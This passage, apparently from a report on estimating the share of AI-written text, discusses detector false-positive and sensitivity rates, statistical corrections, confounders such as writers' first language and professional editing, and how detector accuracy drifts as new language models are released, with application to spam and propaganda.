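The study by Visokay and colleagues applies these ideas most fully. It covers ordinary web pages, but it deals with each source of error in turn, and most of its difficulties would be worse for spam.

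#### Sampling

The pages come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages in that month's copy. Visokay and colleagues used 71 of these crawls, from January 2019 to August 2026, and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. Because the archive indexes all its pages, they could draw a sample knowing every page's chance of selection.

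They sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many important sites link to a site. For each crawl, they sampled up to 20,000 sites across the tiers, including all of the roughly 900 most central ones, and drew random pages from each. They did this because they wanted to compare groups, and a simple random sample of pages would have contained few from small groups.

#### Two unlike detectors

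The main detector was Open Pangram, a language model that its developers fine-tuned on labelled examples. The team also ran Binoculars, a perplexity-based detector, on the pages with English text. The two have different designs and share no labelled training data, so there was reason to hope they would make different mistakes.

The team set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human texts in a standard test collection. They then ran both detectors on the 30 crawls from before 2022, where nearly every flag should be a false positive.

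| Pages from before 2022 | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

The 1% false-positive rate did not hold on web pages. If 20% of both English-only and bilingual pages involved AI, Open Pangram, with a sensitivity of 72%, would flag about 18% of the English-only pages and 37% of the bilingual ones. Comparing the flagged shares would wrongly suggest that AI use was twice as common on bilingual pages. The false positives also clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to site templates rather than to the writing.

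The controls would be misleading if early machine-written text was already common on the web. To check, the team ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. The same company makes both detectors, so Pangram 4 should have caught many of those 1,593 pages if they had contained machine-written text.

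#### Sensitivity

Researchers have no set of web pages known to be AI-written, so Visokay and colleagues measured sensitivity on public test collections. On the fully AI-generated texts in RAID, a large collection made mostly with models from around 2023, Open Pangram caught 72.0% and Binoculars 72.7%. On essays and scientific texts that people co-wrote with current models, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars only 34%.

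The team left out test results on the kind of data Open Pangram was trained on. Including them would have raised the detector's measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 0.725 to 0.899 and lowered the estimated AI share by about a fifth. Overstating a detector's sensitivity therefore makes the estimated AI share too low.

In languages other than English, Open Pangram caught 36.3% of the AI texts. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the same texts, so Open Pangram missed detectable signs of AI. At a sensitivity of 36.3%, each percentage point of flags above the false positive rate adds nearly three points to the estimated share of AI texts. The 36.3% figure is also only a rough average, because more than half of the sample's non-English pages were in languages that none of the test collections covered.

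#### The model

Instead of applying the correction once, the team estimated the AI share and the error rates together. They divided pages into groups by language, length, PageRank tier and type of web address (such as .com or .gov), and gave each group its own AI share in each crawl. If a group has an AI share $\theta$, the probability that both detectors flag one of its pages is

$$P(\text{both flag}) = \theta\,s_1 s_2 + (1-\theta)\,f_1 f_2,$$

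where the subscripts stand for the two detectors. The other three outcomes have similar formulas, with $1-s$ or $1-f$ for a detector that doesn't flag the page. The model finds the values that best fit all the outcomes, the control pages and the sensitivity tests together.

A hierarchical model like this one shares information between related groups. A small group, such as short bilingual pages on .gov sites, has too few pages for a reliable estimate of its own, so the model pulls its estimate towards those of groups with the same language, length or type of address. The model lets false positive rates vary with all four characteristics, but it lets sensitivity vary only between English and non-English pages, because the test collections are too small for finer divisions.

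The last step is poststratification, which weights each group by its real size. Suppose half the sampled pages come from central websites with an AI share of 12% and half from peripheral ones with 27%. The sample average is 19.5%, but if peripheral sites hold 90% of all pages, the right figure is 25.5%. The team could do this because Common Crawl's index gave them the number of pages in each group or a good basis for estimating it.

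The estimated AI share of pages in August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4% (if the model is right, the true value lies in this range with 95% probability). The share was 32.8% for English-only pages, 20.2% for bilingual pages and 17.0% for pages without English.

#### Whether the errors are independent

Multiplying $s_1$ by $s_2$ and $f_1$ by $f_2$ is correct only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. If each detector flags 5% of human pages and their errors are independent, both will flag 0.25% of human pages, so agreement between them is strong evidence of AI. If they make their mistakes on the same pages, both will flag the same 5%, and the second detector's agreement adds no evidence.

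Visokay and colleagues tested whether two detectors' false positives were independent, using 1.77 million old pages that were either English or bilingual. The detectors had 5,278 false positives in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

The two detectors' misses were not independent. On RAID, both detectors flagged the same 1,670 of 2,891 AI texts, compared with the 1,512 expected under independence, so some texts were harder for both. The model therefore gives two misses too much weight as evidence of a human writer, which makes its estimate of the AI share too low. The team expects the effect to be small but has not measured it.

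Binoculars also did much worse on real pages than on the test collections. Its estimated sensitivity on the old web pages was under 5%, compared with 34% to 73% in the tests, though the model allowed for a higher value after 2021. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. The estimate therefore depends mostly on Open Pangram, and the independence of the false positives is less reassuring than it seems.

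#### How firm the 24% is

The credible interval is less than two percentage points wide, but it depends on the model being right, and in particular on the detectors' error rates having changed at most once after 2021. Visokay and colleagues fitted 16 other versions of the model. With a time trend and one change in the error rates, the estimate was between 22.3% and 24.2%. With no change allowed, it was 27.7%, though that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false positive rate drift freely, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. Flags can increase because there is more AI text or because more human text is flagged by mistake, and with no new controls after 2021, the data can't fully separate the two.

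The estimates for English-only pages stayed between 32.2% and 33.6% in the versions with one change and a time trend. The estimates for pages without English varied more, from 13.3% to 18.4%, because the team had only one detector for them and a poor measure of its sensitivity. AI text was more common on English-only pages in every version, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Simpler approaches

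*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), by the US polling and research organisation Pew Research Center, used the same archive and main detector but applied no correction. It covered 490,000 English-language pages, 10,000 from each of 49 crawls, and found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten pages in July 2026. This is less than a third of the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English-only pages a month later.

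The correction accounts for only part of the difference. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, and they calculate that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English-language pages if those pages were included. Pew's figure also depends heavily on which pages it counts. According to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026), it rises to more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. The 10% is lower because it includes older human-written pages that are still online.

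#### Papers on arXiv

In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science because, it said, LLMs were producing so many of them. Elazar and Antoniak tested this claim on titles and abstracts, using both Pangram's commercial detector and the mixture estimator.

On computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, the detector made no false positives. The mixture estimator, however, gave an AI share of 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers, when the right answer was close to zero. Review papers apparently used more of the estimator's marker words before LLMs did. Elazar and Antoniak therefore corrected each type of paper separately:

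$$p = \frac{q-f}{1-f}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula with a sensitivity of 100%. The corrected AI share for 2025 was 28.2% for review papers and 18.9% for other papers. Working backwards, the uncorrected estimates must have been about 38% and 20%, so the correction cut the gap between the two types of paper from about 17 points to 9. Without separate controls for each type, much of the apparent excess of AI text in review papers would have come from how people write reviews.

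The corrected figure of 28% for 2025 assumes, generously, that the method misses no AI-involved reviews. If it caught only 80% of them, the figure would be 37%. So 28% is a lower bound, like the estimates from marker words, provided that the false positive rate is right.

Pangram's detector showed a steeper rise in the AI share of review papers, from 7.4% in 2023 to 43.3% in 2025, compared with 12.9% to 28.2% for the corrected mixture estimate. If both methods had stable sensitivity and accurately corrected for false positives, the ratio between their figures would be the same every year. But the detector's figure was lower in 2023 and higher in 2025, so for at least one method the error rates changed or the correction was off. The methods also count somewhat different things, but both show a steep rise and a higher AI share among review papers.

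The results also depended on which text was tested. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full texts of 430 computer science papers whose titles and abstracts it had flagged, the detector flagged only 58% of those full texts.

An even simpler approach is to subtract the false positive rate from the share of texts flagged, with no further correction. Visokay and colleagues describe a study of peer reviews that did this and reported the result as a lower bound.

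### What goes wrong with abusive text

All of these studies had advantages that analysts of spam, fraud and propaganda usually lack.

#### Borrowed error rates

Edwards and colleagues think that the lack of suitable information about accuracy is perhaps the largest barrier to using the correction at all.

The rate that a detector's developer reports for news articles or essays may be far off for abusive text. The rate jumped from 1% to 28.5% on bilingual pages, which spam resembles in some ways, since much of it is built from templates and some of it mixes languages. The rate may also depend on who wrote the text.

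A security company that has kept its old mail can do better, because phishing emails from 2019 to 2021 are good controls for those from 2025 if the company collected both in the same way. If it has since improved its filters and now catches subtler emails, the old ones no longer represent the human-written part of the new ones. An analyst could partly correct for this by running the current filter on the stored mail.

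#### No agreed population

The web-page study could sample from Common Crawl, but nobody has a list of all the spam or propaganda in circulation. Fraudsters hide, and even messages from political candidates, who want voters to find them, are hard to list. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, had to combine several sources to find the names of 12,977 candidates for US office because no central dataset exists. They found 8,171 campaign websites and 4,246 accounts on X, and dropped texts under 70 tokens because their detector couldn't handle them.

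Researchers studying propaganda can usually examine only the accounts that someone has already exposed. If investigators found some of those accounts because of chatbot error messages in their posts, the AI share among them will be higher than in propaganda generally, and the Rogan-Gladen correction can't fix that. Poststratification can't fix a skewed sample of scams either, because nobody knows how many romance scams, fake invoices and parcel scams there are. A company can still limit its conclusions to a population it can count, such as all the mail its filters blocked in one month.

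#### Near-duplicates

Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that pages from the same website tend to resemble each other, which their model doesn't account for. The effect is probably modest in their sample, which has a median of only six pages per site, but it would be much larger for the near-identical copies in a spam campaign.

Duplicates also distort the controls. Suppose a company's controls are 5,000 old phishing emails, 600 of which come from one human-written campaign that the detector always flags. If the detector flags 3% of the rest, the measured false positive rate is 14.6%. If it then flags 30% of this year's emails and has a sensitivity of 72%, the estimated AI share is 27%. But if that campaign has since ended and the false positive rate is now 3%, the correct estimate is 39%.

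Analysts can at least measure the uncertainty that this causes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* gets its error margins by recalculating the estimate 10,000 times, each time drawing whole papers at random instead of individual pairs of comments, and redrawing the sensitivity and the false positive rate. Drawing whole campaigns this way would show how much a spam estimate depends on a few of them. Analysts also have to choose between the AI share of messages and the AI share of campaigns, which can differ widely if a single LLM-written template accounts for a third of the mail.

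#### Unknown sensitivity

Old abusive messages provide human-written examples, but analysts have no equivalent source of abuse known to be AI-written, especially by current models. Collections of ordinary text are a poor substitute, since Open Pangram's sensitivity on English text ranged from 66% to 100% across them. The table shows the estimated AI share for several possible error rates when a detector flags 30% of messages.

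| False positive rate | Sensitivity 36% | Sensitivity 72% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 41% | 31% |
| 4.5% | 81% | 38% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 32% | 24% |
| 28.5% | 20% | 3% | 2% |

An analyst who knows neither rate can say almost nothing about the AI share, since flagging 30% of texts is compatible with shares from 2% to 83%. Good controls establish which row of the table applies, but not which column. When there are no validation data, Edwards and colleagues recommend calculating the result for a range of plausible values and leaving out combinations that give impossible results.

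The uncertainty would matter less for trends if sensitivity stayed constant, even at an unknown level. Every estimate would then be off by a similar factor, so a doubling of AI use would still look like a doubling. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of disease surveillance, uses the correction for weekly estimates and notes that it is unbiased in large samples only if the test's characteristics are constant. Medical tests rarely change, but attackers can switch to a new LLM at any time, which could change the sensitivity.

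If an analyst has good controls but doesn't know the detector's sensitivity, the most defensible figure is the lower bound from the arXiv study. With 30% of messages flagged and a false positive rate of 4.5%, at least 27% of all messages involve AI, however many the detector missed. If the detector now wrongly flags human-written messages more often than it did in the older controls, even this bound is too high.

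## Who is writing: first language, editing, genre and other confounders

The Rogan-Gladen correction needs a false positive rate, which can differ widely between groups of people who have never used an LLM, as it did between English-only and bilingual web pages. Anything that changes a text feature without a change in AI use is a confounder, and the best-known one is the writer's first language.

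### The TOEFL essays

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven widely used detectors on human-written essays. They used 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

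The proposed explanation is that people writing in a second language use a smaller range of words and constructions, which makes their text more predictable. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. The team also looked at 1,574 papers accepted for a machine learning conference with deadlines before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than the others, even among papers with similar review scores, though the statistical evidence was modest (p ≈ 0.03).

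To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average flagged share fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the words in the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

The second experiment is weaker than it looks because ChatGPT had rewritten the American essays, so the detectors may have picked up its involvement rather than the simpler words. The first experiment is more striking for the same reason. Under the broad definition, the share of TOEFL essays with AI involvement rose from zero to 100%, yet the share flagged fell by four fifths. Anyone using these detectors to measure prevalence would have concluded that AI use had fallen sharply.

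The gap between 61% and 5% may not be due to language alone, since the two groups also differed in age, task and source. Essays on a test-preparation topic may follow memorised templates, which also lower perplexity. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already four years old.

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 16 detectors and 41,743 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of them English learners. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag the learners' essays, but the effect was both statistically significant and more than a minor influence on the errors for only four. For Binoculars, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.01. The team adjusted for perplexity, through which first language is thought to affect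 detection, so the adjusted effects may understate the bias. But most of the unadjusted differences were small too.

*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found the reverse pattern in Czech. It compared 450 essays by people learning Czech with 450 by Czech schoolchildren, and the learners' essays were less predictable, with an average log-perplexity of 3.48 against 3.19. When the team applied the same method to the English essays from 2023, the non-native writers' essays were again more predictable (2.50 against 2.99). They argue that a limited vocabulary lowers perplexity while spelling and grammar mistakes raise it. Czech has complicated word endings, which give learners more to get wrong. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which effect is stronger in a given language.

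### What professional editing does to the scores

A cleaner way to study style is to hold the author and the content fixed. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) does this with 135,389 documents that non-native English writers sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2025, each paired with the version a native-speaking editor returned. About half were academic work and more than a third were admissions documents. Jeong works for Wordvice, which supplied the data and has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited text. Wordvice's policy allowed editors to use AI tools only to catch mechanical errors.

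In the median document, the editors' additions and deletions came to 17.5% of the original's length. Readability scores alone would not have revealed this editing, because the average Flesch-Kincaid grade in a sample of 6,000 pairs fell only from 14.51 to 14.42. Sentences became 0.84 words shorter, which on its own would lower the grade by about 0.33, but longer words offset most of that.

Detectors flagged some documents in the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, when almost none of the texts could have involved an LLM. The table shows the share that some of the detectors flagged.

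| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa (trained classifier) | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR (trained classifier) | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ (token probabilities) | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The same edits made documents look more human to MAGE and more machine-like to LastDE+. Heavier editing had larger effects. MAGE's average AI score fell by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. (Elsewhere the paper gives MAGE's flagged shares as 16.7% and 7.6%, so the levels are uncertain, but the direction is the same.)

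The range from 0% to 100% is less informative than it seems, because it depends on the thresholds Park and colleagues chose. They converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For average log probability, this flagged any text with an average surprise below 5. The human texts that Al Ali and colleagues scored, though with a different model, averaged between 2.3 and 3.5, so a threshold of 5 would flag nearly all human writing.

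The 0.1% for Binoculars is doubtful for another reason. The original method treats a low ratio as a sign of AI, but the paper's printed conversion formula gives higher ratios higher AI scores. If the team used the formula as printed, the average score corresponds to a ratio of about 0.905, just above Binoculars' usual threshold of 0.901. A large share of these human manuscripts could then have been classified as AI-written.

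The comparison between each original and its edited version is more reliable. The paper states that these paired differences don't depend on the threshold. That is true of the average scores but not of the share of texts flagged, since a detector that already flags every original can't flag more after editing. Editing moved the scores in opposite directions for different detectors, regardless of the threshold. The study did not apply the same editing to AI-written texts, so it can't show whether editing makes human and AI text harder to tell apart or merely shifts the scores of both.

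### Newer commercial detectors

The detectors in the editing study were all public research tools. Two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, did far better in three recent tests on human writing, and neither flagged a single text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran both on 200 texts from the RAID collection. The research group Epoch AI tested them on 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

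| Test | Kinds of text | Human texts | Highest rate consistent with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Abstracts, Wikipedia, Reddit, news | 200 | 1.5% |
| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction, scientific writing | 495 | 0.6% |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts in four fields | 306 | 1.0% |

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts will still flag none in a sample of 200 about one time in seven. To allow for this, the last column gives the highest false positive rate that would produce no false positives at least 5% of the time.

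Jabarian and Imas (2025) reached a similar result in a larger test, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, where Pangram was the only tool that could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Their roughly 2,000 human passages covered blogs, consumer reviews, news, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, according to Chicago Booth. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a newer version, Pangram 4.1, flagged none of the fully human documents and 96.7% of the fully AI-written ones.

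Other products did much worse on the same texts. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Originality.ai flagged 19 of Epoch AI's 495 human passages (3.8%). When the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tested detectors on professional writing, some recognised all of it as human and others got every text wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. The Guild attributes the errors to LLMs having learned from this kind of prose.

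The best evidence on non-native writers comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, which found that GPTZero's false positive rate on the old essays, already near zero overall, was no higher for international applicants or for those who had submitted English test scores. The applicants wrote 250 to 500 words for a competitive American master's programme, and most were presumably good writers of English, so weaker writers may fare worse. Al Ali and colleagues tested Plagramme, a commercial detector, which flagged only 2% of the essays by learners of Czech but 23% of the same 91 TOEFL essays from 2023, and none of the American ones. The 23% is much lower than 61%, but the gap between the groups remained. Plagramme's scores on the English essays hardly correlated with perplexity, so something else about the TOEFL essays must have triggered it.

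Researchers disagree about whether better engineering can remove the bias. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors, like perplexity scores, mostly measure how typical the writing is. A simple classifier added to a model with no detection training matched or beat Binoculars in 18 of 20 settings. If this argument is right, detectors of this kind can't stop penalising people who write typical prose without losing some of their ability to detect AI text. But Al Ali and colleagues found only weak correlations (0.2 or less on average) between perplexity and the scores of three detectors. The near-zero rates for international applicants also suggest that the best products use more than typicality.

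None of these tests included spam, fraud or propaganda. A detector that never flags fully human text may also still flag writing by people who used AI a little. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of the 306 old abstracts, giving it only the abstract. Pangram then flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. The prompt allowed more than grammar corrections, so the rates for a pure grammar check could be lower. But two detectors with identical false positive rates could still flag very different numbers of texts in a population where most people use AI only to polish their writing.

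### Dialect, age, schooling and disability

Differences between groups of native speakers are less well established. Stowe and colleagues found that gender or race alone had little effect. Most detectors flagged essays by students from poorer families less often than those by better-off students, the opposite of what the bias against English learners might suggest. However, they flagged non-White English learners much more often than White ones. Human judges showed no such biases, but their accuracy was no better than chance, at 45% to 53%.

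Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, used four open detectors to compare dialects, ages and levels of formality. All three work at Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly. Their scores are hard to interpret because they say they evaluated only human texts but report varying precision, which shouldn't happen when every text has the same correct label. If the scores are taken at face value, one detector, Desklib, had a recall of 0.20 on African American English, 0.26 on Singaporean English and 0.35 on Standard American English. On school essays, its recall ranged from 0.65 to 0.99. The dialect samples were informal messages, so the kind of text apparently mattered more than the dialect. Recall also fell with the age of bloggers, from 0.92 for teenagers to 0.80 for people in their forties.

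There is some evidence that detectors flag autistic people's writing slightly more often. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. After adjustment for length and other features, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums, and they were 50% higher when the study cut all the posts to 300 words. Forum membership is only a rough guide to who is autistic, and the detector was built to detect GPT-2 text. The difference is half a percentage point or less, which would hardly affect an estimate of prevalence but could matter a great deal to an individual accused of using AI.

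### Genre, formatting and translation

Doughman, Afzal and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, found that classifiers were highly sensitive to changes in style and text complexity. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on Czech books and newspapers. It wrongly flagged 1% of human texts of the same kind as AI-generated, but 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021.

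The wording of the instructions can also change how machine-like a text scores. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had LLMs write pairs of Russian texts, using the same model and task but different instructions for each text in a pair. Between the two versions, three measures of machine-likeness went down and a fourth, an LLM judge's score, went up. Kirichenko also found that a document's source alone was enough to separate the human and machine texts in the collection perfectly.

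Formatting can have the same effect. In one of Kirichenko's tests, removing only the emphasis markers changed a confident machine verdict to a human one, because the software then counted different lines as headings. Al Ali and colleagues found that one of the Czech classifiers flagged 28% of the schoolchildren's essays when the files contained non-breaking spaces, which are invisible characters that prevent a line break, and 58% when they contained ordinary spaces. Emails are full of invisible characters and markup, and two mail archives may well have cleaned them differently.

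#### Fields of research

Genre can also affect how much AI use a detector catches, as Karr and colleagues' abstracts from 2023 to 2025 show. Nobody knows which of these abstracts involved AI, but the team measured how often each detector flagged them before and after Gemini refined them. The rate after refinement gives a rough sensitivity for each field. Since neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts, dividing the original rate by the rate after refinement gives an estimate of the share that involved AI.

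| Field | Pangram: flagged as published | Flagged after refinement | Estimated share | GPTZero: flagged as published | Flagged after refinement | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% | 73.7% | 3% | 1.1% | 46.3% | 2% |
| Computer science | 9.6% | 69.9% | 14% | 6.0% | 36.1% | 17% |
| Political science | 24.1% | 86.1% | 28% | 15.2% | 54.4% | 28% |
| Theology | 26.6% | 92.4% | 29% | 15.2% | 58.2% | 26% |

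Pangram's raw figures are up to twice as high as GPTZero's, but the two detectors' corrected shares are close in every field. The correction also shows that differences in sensitivity can't explain the gap between chemistry and theology. The estimates are rough, with 79 to 95 abstracts per field, and they assume that researchers used AI much as the team's prompt did. They also depend on how well the old controls match current human writing. Both detectors gave higher scores to abstracts with more long and academic words, so if human theologians have come to use more such words since 2015, some of their abstracts were flagged by mistake.

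#### Translation

Machine translation complicates both detecting AI involvement and defining it. Kirichenko cites CoAT, a Russian collection on which a detector correctly classified 99% of freely generated texts but only 62% of machine-translated ones. A translation keeps the author's content and order of ideas, so it may carry fewer of the traits that detectors look for. If a propagandist translates a script with an LLM, AI is involved in the broad sense, but a detector will probably miss much of it. If the propagandist used an older translation program in 2021, no LLM was involved, though a machine chose nearly every word. Analysts who use old propaganda as negative controls need to know whether it includes such translations.

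### A rising trend without any AI

If the share of each group in the population stays constant, differences in false positive rates distort the level of an estimate but not the change over time. The trouble starts when the mix changes. Let $w$ be the share of messages from one group, with a false positive rate of $f_1$, and let everyone else have a rate of $f_2$. If nobody uses AI, the flagged share is

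$$q = w f_1 + (1-w) f_2.$$

Suppose that nobody uses an LLM, and that detectors flag 61% of second-language writers' messages and 5% of other messages, as in the TOEFL study. If second-language writers' share of the messages rises from 20% to 50% over a few years, the flagged share roughly doubles, from 16% (0.2 × 61 + 0.8 × 5) to 33%.

Negative controls don't solve this problem if the analyst treats the population as a single group. An analyst who measures a false positive rate of 16.2% in the first year and assumes a sensitivity of 72% will calculate the later year's AI share as (33 − 16.2)/(72 − 16.2), or 30%, when the true share is zero. With Plagramme's error rates of 23% and 0%, the same change in the mix would raise the flagged share from about 5% to 12%. The change would have no effect with a detector that has no false positives in either group.

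The mix of writers can also hide a real increase in AI use. Suppose half of all messages come from second-language writers, who all start asking ChatGPT to improve their wording. If the detectors respond as they did to the enriched TOEFL essays, the share of messages flagged as AI falls from 33% to about 8%, while the share written with AI help rises from zero to 50%.

Both scenarios are plausible for fraud and propaganda. Many fraudsters don't write in their first language, and propaganda for foreign audiences often starts as a script in another language. The mix of senders also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as when police shut down a gang or a government starts a new campaign abroad.

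The direction of the error is hard to know in advance. Scam emails with many mistakes have high perplexity, like the Czech learners' essays, and correcting them with an LLM would make them more predictable and easier to flag. Scam emails in simple, correct English are more like the TOEFL essays, and an LLM that improves their vocabulary could make them harder to flag. A single collection of spam probably contains both kinds.

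### Stratified and paired comparisons

Analysts usually handle a changing mix of groups by stratifying. They apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to each group separately, as Elazar and Antoniak did with review papers and other papers, and then weight the results by group size. In the example, the detector flags 61% of the second-language group's messages in both years. That is its false positive rate for the group, so the group's estimated AI share is zero in both years. An analyst who only wants the trend can keep the weights fixed at their first-year values, which gives a flagged share of 16% in both years.

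Stratification can't fix the estimate for a group in which the detector barely works. With a sensitivity of 72% and a false positive rate of 61%, the correction divides by the difference, which is only 11 points. If the analyst assumes a false positive rate of 59% when it is actually 61%, the estimated AI share for that group will be 15% even if the true share is zero.

Group-specific controls work well when the detector is good. In the admissions study, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic applicants in 2025. Its false positive rate was near zero in both groups, so detector errors related to first language are unlikely to explain the gap.

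In *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, Mikros (2025) argues for similar checks before experts rely on AI detection in court, where American judges consider a technique's known error rate. He wants researchers to measure error and bias across diverse populations.

Unlike admissions offices, spam filters don't know who the writers are, but they could try to infer a writer's background from the text. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025), GPT-4o guessed whether the writers of school essays were native speakers, and was right 75% to 87% of the time when it gave a definite answer. That isn't accurate enough to remove the confounding. Suppose a program puts 20% of each group into the wrong stratum. As second-language writers grow from 20% to 50% of senders, the share of the "second-language" stratum who really are second-language writers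 grows from 50% to 80%, and the share of that stratum that gets flagged rises from 33% to 50%, again without any sender using AI.

Inferring the group from the text is also a problem because AI use can change the result. A second-language writer who has an LLM polish an email will look more like a native speaker, so the program will put the email in the wrong stratum because of the AI involvement the analyst wants to measure. Information from outside the text is safer, such as the servers a campaign uses, the hours its operators work or the group to which investigators have already attributed it.

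Paired designs compare each writer or text with itself, so they don't require defining groups. The simplest version follows the same attackers from before ChatGPT to the present, which would also have helped with the Darktrace figures. Stable traits such as first language then cancel out, provided the same people are still writing. But hiring a human editor can also change the scores. In the Wordvice documents, human editing alone lowered the share flagged by MAGE by 13 points and raised the share flagged by LastDE+ by 7, so a shift of that size in a gang's emails is not enough to show AI involvement.

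When analysts have an LLM correct or rewrite a gang's old emails to see what shift to expect, they should also have a human editor correct the same emails. If the gang's recent emails resemble the LLM versions and not the human-edited ones, AI becomes the more likely explanation. When propaganda appears in several languages, analysts can compare versions of the same script. The content is the same, so if a detector flags the English versions far more often than the Arabic ones, the difference must come from the language, the translation or the detector.

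## How the signal drifts as models and people change

A detector's flagged share can rise or fall while AI use stays the same, because the detector's error rates change over time. In the notation of the Rogan-Gladen correction, with the subscript $t$ for the date, the flagged share is

$$q_t = s_t\,p_t + f_t\,(1-p_t).$$

Even if the mix of writers stays constant, three processes can change $s_t$ and $f_t$. LLM companies release models that write differently, which mainly affects the sensitivity. People pick up LLM habits, which raises the false positive rate, or learn to avoid them, which lowers the sensitivity. Topics, formats and fashions in writing also change for reasons unrelated to LLMs, so human texts stop resembling the ones analysts used for calibration.

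Which of these matters most depends on how common AI use is. If 40% of messages involve AI, a 10-point fall in sensitivity lowers the flagged share by 4 points, and a 10-point rise in the false positive rate raises it by 6. If only 5% involve AI, the same changes lower it by 0.5 points and raise it by 9.5.

### Old detectors and new models

The most detailed evidence on new models comes from Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 LLM versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dating from June 2023 to August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018. Each version condensed an abstract into bullet points, then expanded these into a new abstract. Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers on the originals and the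 rewrites, and set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of other human-written abstracts from the journal.

| Rewrites used for training | Share of a version's rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| The same version | 99.9% (median) |
| The same version and all earlier ones from the company | 99.3% (median) |
| Earlier versions from the company only | 85.5% or more for 18 of 20 versions, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
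| GPT-4 only, never updated | At most 0.6% for GPT-5 and every later OpenAI version |

The third row describes the usual situation on the day a model comes out. Most new versions were similar enough to their predecessors for the old detectors to keep working, but GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the first model with downloadable weights in Meta's Muse family, were not. Detectors' performance fell in jumps, so a detector's age is a poor guide to whether it still works. A detector trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from September 2024 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8 from August 2026.

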